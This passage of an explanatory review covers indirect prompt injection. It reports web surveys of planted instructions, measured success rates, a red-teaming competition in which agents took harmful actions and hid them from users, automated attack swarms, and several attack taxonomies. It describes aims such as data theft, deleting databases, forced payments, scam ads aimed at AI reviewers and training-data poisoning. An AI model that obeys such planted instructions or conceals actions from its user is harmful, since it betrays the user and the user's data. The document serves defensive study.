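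| Stealing data | 13 | Information gathering |

The numbers add up to more than 15,387 because an injection could have several labels. Most of the disruptive injections are crude instructions to produce useless output, such as a list of random numbers. Of the 13 attempts at data theft, nine targeted the model's standing instructions, which belong to the developer, not the user. Only four targeted other secrets.

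Thousands of injections were defensive. Some site owners forbid AI programs to reuse personal details or to train on copyrighted text. Others set traps, such as a sign-up form that tells any AI filling it in to include a certain word, which reveals that it is a bot. The 2023 taxonomy has no category for this because it sorts attacks by what an attacker wants, and these site owners want AI programs to leave them alone. But their instructions can still make an assistant refuse to summarise a page for a user. Judged by its effect, this is an availability attack because the user loses the service.

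In the survey's Common Crawl sample, site operators had written about 81% of the injections themselves. Visitors' comments and posts accounted for 1.8%, so the 2023 scenario of an attacker who leaves a payload on someone else's page is rare, at least in this sample. Most of the pages had archived copies from a year earlier, and 65.8% of those copies already contained an injection.

The tiny number of data thefts found is weak evidence that few people attempt them. The search could find only known phrases, nearly all in English, and it missed images, pages behind a login and sites that show the payload only to AI agents. A careful thief has good reasons to avoid stock phrases on public pages. The search would have missed the EchoLeak email, for example, both because it was in a private mailbox and because its instructions were addressed to a human reader. Khodayari and colleagues describe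 their count as a lower bound, and it probably undercounts the most capable attackers the most. Their choice of phrases also helps explain why 99% of the injections they found tried to replace the model's task outright, since many of the phrases were commands to do that.

Thomas Brunner, Yu-Han Liu and Moni Pande of Google published a similar scan of Common Crawl in April 2026. They found pranks, hidden advertising, attempts to keep AI agents away and a few amateurish attempts to steal data or delete files. One site lured AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. Another asked AI summarizers to add context readers would need, which is hardly an attack. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no totals, so the increase could be from a very small base.

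Unit 42 reported more serious aims in March 2026, based on its own security monitoring. Irrelevant output was the most common intent, at 28.6%, followed by data destruction at 14.2% and getting past AI content moderation at 9.5%. In the Khodayari survey, destructive commands and similar code made up only about 1%. The two samples differ too much to tell which figure is more typical, and Unit 42 published percentages without a total count.

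All three surveys counted attempts, whether or not they succeeded. The most elaborate page Unit 42 found was a scam advertisement for "military" glasses, with 24 injections meant to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on a real advertising system.

### How often planted instructions work

Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different injections from those they had found and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. When the page arrived as plain text, the models followed the injection in 3.9% of trials, and small models did so in 8%. The rate was 1.1% when the models received the page's HTML code or a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it, and 0.2% when they received the server's raw response.

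This is probably because conversion to plain text removes the signs that somebody hid the instruction, so text with a font size of zero looks like any other sentence. The snapshots are the best evidence for this, since only 3.5% of their trials ended in an error. The HTML and raw figures look better than they should, because the long files overflowed some models' context windows and more than a fifth of those trials ended in an error. In six trials, a model pointed out the injection and then followed it anyway.

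These were summaries by models without tools, and the injections were mostly crude. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how well skilled people can attack agents. Their company, Gray Swan, ran a public competition with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Competing for a share of $40,000, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models from 2025.

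In each scenario, the attacker could fill one slot in an email, file or web page that an agent was about to read. The attacker tried to make the agent take a specific harmful action, such as marking an email about an urgent contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, the attacker also had to keep the agent from mentioning the action in its answer to the user. Attackers could try as often as they liked and watch how the agent responded.

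Attackers succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of scenarios in which attackers found at least one working injection was much higher, at 13 of 37 for Claude Opus 4.5 and all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The rates per attempt cover almost the same range as those from the web survey, but they measure different things. In the survey's trials, each injection was a finished text that its author had not tailored to the model under test, so the rate estimates how often a summariser would follow injected instructions in a page like those already on the web. The competition's rate includes every failed draft that preceded a working attack. A real attacker can discard those drafts in private and send only the version that worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models they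 had originally worked against, at least half succeeded again. For a user whose agent reads a finished attack, that success rate is more relevant than 0.5%.

But the competitors had advantages that most attackers lack. They could read the whole conversation before writing their payload, and they knew exactly which action to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability within a single turn. The bound applies only to concealed attacks, because an attack usually counted as a failure if the agent carried out the harmful action but disclosed it. The most robust models carried out the harmful action 1% to 3% of the time.

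The same model can have very different attack success rates on different tests. Attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 1.3% of attempts in the competition, but in 8.4% of those in *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October. The average for all models on the benchmark was 19.6%. Haiku's score for completing the user's task also fell from 75% to 52.6% under attack. An injection can therefore fail to achieve the attacker's goal and still ruin the user's result, which an attack success rate doesn't measure.

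Attackers can also automate the search for a working payload. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), groups of AI agents attacked two Gemini models and used a leaderboard to find promising strategies. The strongest attacking model was better than the others at rewording a payload to avoid suspicion.

The competition did not support the 2023 prediction that better models would be easier to attack. Across the 13 models, higher scores on a difficult science test went with slightly lower attack success, but the correlation was weak (−0.31) and not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on the test, but attackers succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini. Among the three Claude models, the most capable was the hardest to hijack. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general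 ability.

Robustness also affects which attacks carry over from one model to another. Attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model, while none of the attacks collected from the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. A developer who tests only against attacks that worked on weaker models may therefore get a misleadingly good result. One template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

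### Overlaps and gaps in the six categories

The taxonomy sorts attacks by aim, which has so far kept it applicable to new techniques, as Greshake and colleagues intended. HashJack and poisoned tool descriptions are newer ways to deliver a payload, so a 2023 list of techniques would have needed new entries for them. But researchers used both to steal data, an aim the taxonomy already covered.

However, some of the six categories contain techniques as well as aims. Persistence comes under intrusion, but attackers use it to achieve something else. The companies behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons wanted assistants to remember them so that the assistants would recommend them more favorably, an aim that falls under manipulated content. Greshake and colleagues point out that persistence would also make an availability attack worse, since the damage would continue in later sessions. Similarly,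 a worm is a technique that can spread any payload, from a pirate accent to data theft.

Attacks that use links create a different overlap between categories. The 2023 paper classes a fake gift card as fraud and a fake warning about a Microsoft account as malware, but in both examples the chatbot pressures the user into clicking a link and confirming an account. The attacks differ only in the page behind the link, which might ask for a password or install harmful software, and could easily do both. If the page collects a password, the attack also fits information gathering, whose definition includes credentials. Without a rule for such cases, two people counting attacks by category can get different totals from the same data.

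Some newer attacks don't clearly fit any category. Unit 42 found hidden instructions for agents to delete a database, and Google found commands to wipe the user's computer. The availability category covers attacks that make the model slow or useless, but a model that deletes files on command still works normally. Intrusion is about gaining access, which these agents already have and misuse.

Forced payments are also hard to classify. On other sites, Unit 42 found instructions for agents to buy running shoes, make a donation or send $5,000 through PayPal. Fraud is the closest category, but the 2023 paper describes it as deceiving users, and here the user may never see the false message. The scam advertisement for glasses is even harder to classify, because it manipulates an AI reviewer's verdict and the people who lose money are shoppers who never used that system.

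These gaps exist mainly because applications can now do more. Most of the harm in the 2023 tests depended on a person acting on the model's output, but an agent with a payment tool or database access can cause harm directly.

### Three other classifications

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, replaces the six categories of Greshake et al. (2023) with three broader classes of indirect prompt injection: attacks on availability, integrity and privacy. It takes many of its examples from the 2023 paper, so most of the six categories are easy to map onto the three classes.

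| 2023 category | NIST class | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Privacy, sometimes with integrity | Forwarding private email, coaxing a user into giving their name |
| Fraud | Integrity | Sending users to fake login pages |
| Malware | Integrity | Links to harmful downloads, worms |
| Intrusion | Mostly integrity | Making an agent carry out the attacker's task |
| Manipulated content | Integrity | False summaries, hidden sources |
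| Availability | Availability | Slow background tasks, blocked tools, corrupted searches |

The broad classes solve some of the problems above. A forced payment or a deleted database counts as an integrity attack, because the agent performs the attacker's task instead of the user's. Worms and hidden payloads count as techniques rather than goals. But the integrity class covers most of the taxonomy, including scams, worms and political censorship, which have little in common for someone trying to prevent them.

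NIST's scheme is most useful for identifying which property a defence protects. For example, never loading images from addresses that the model has written protects privacy by closing the route EchoLeak used to send data out, but it doesn't prevent false summaries. A security team can use the three classes to check that its defences don't all protect the same property.

Rossi, Michel and colleagues (2024), in *An Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, sorted attacks by point of entry. They kept the active, passive and user-driven methods from the 2023 paper and dropped "hidden" as a separate class, which avoids its overlap with the other three. Their fourth class is "virtual" prompt injection, in which the attacker plants examples in the data used to train a model to follow instructions. The model then behaves on certain topics as if its prompt contained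 an extra command. Rossi's team cites earlier work in which very few poisoned examples skewed a large share of the answers on a chosen topic.

It is doubtful whether tampering with a model's training data belongs with indirect prompt injection. When the model gives its skewed answer, the context contains no payload that a filter on incoming emails and web pages could detect. NIST classifies the attack separately, as data poisoning. Including it does make sense for Rossi and colleagues, who wanted a checklist to help developers decide which inputs need checking and who should check them. The application's developer can screen email, but only whoever trains the model can inspect the training data. Rossi and colleagues compiled the indirect classes from other people's reports and didn't test them, partly because a fair test would have exposed unsuspecting people to the attacks.

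Unit 42 describes each attack twice, once by what the attacker wants and once by how they built the payload. The glasses advertisement, for example, has one intent, getting past moderation, but uses many tricks to hide its text and disguise its commands. Because the two descriptions are independent, Unit 42 never has to choose between classifying an attack by a technique such as encoding and by an aim such as fraud. Defenders can use the payload description to see what a detector has to recognise, and the intent to help decide which detections need attention first.

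Unit 42 ranks attackers' intents by severity. It rates nonsense output as low, biased reviews and hiring decisions as medium, scams and forced payments as high, and data destruction and leaks as critical. The boundaries aren't always clear. Keeping bots away from a site's content counts as low and making an assistant refuse to process a page counts as medium, but one hidden sentence could do both.

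A more serious weakness is that the ranking assumes the attack works. Unit 42 ranked attacks by intent because defenders seldom learn which payloads succeed. As a result, a one-line command to delete a database is rated critical even if the only program that reads it is a chatbot with no database access. Google thought the simple deletion command it found was unlikely to succeed. An organisation that uses the scale still has to adjust each rating for what its own agents can access.
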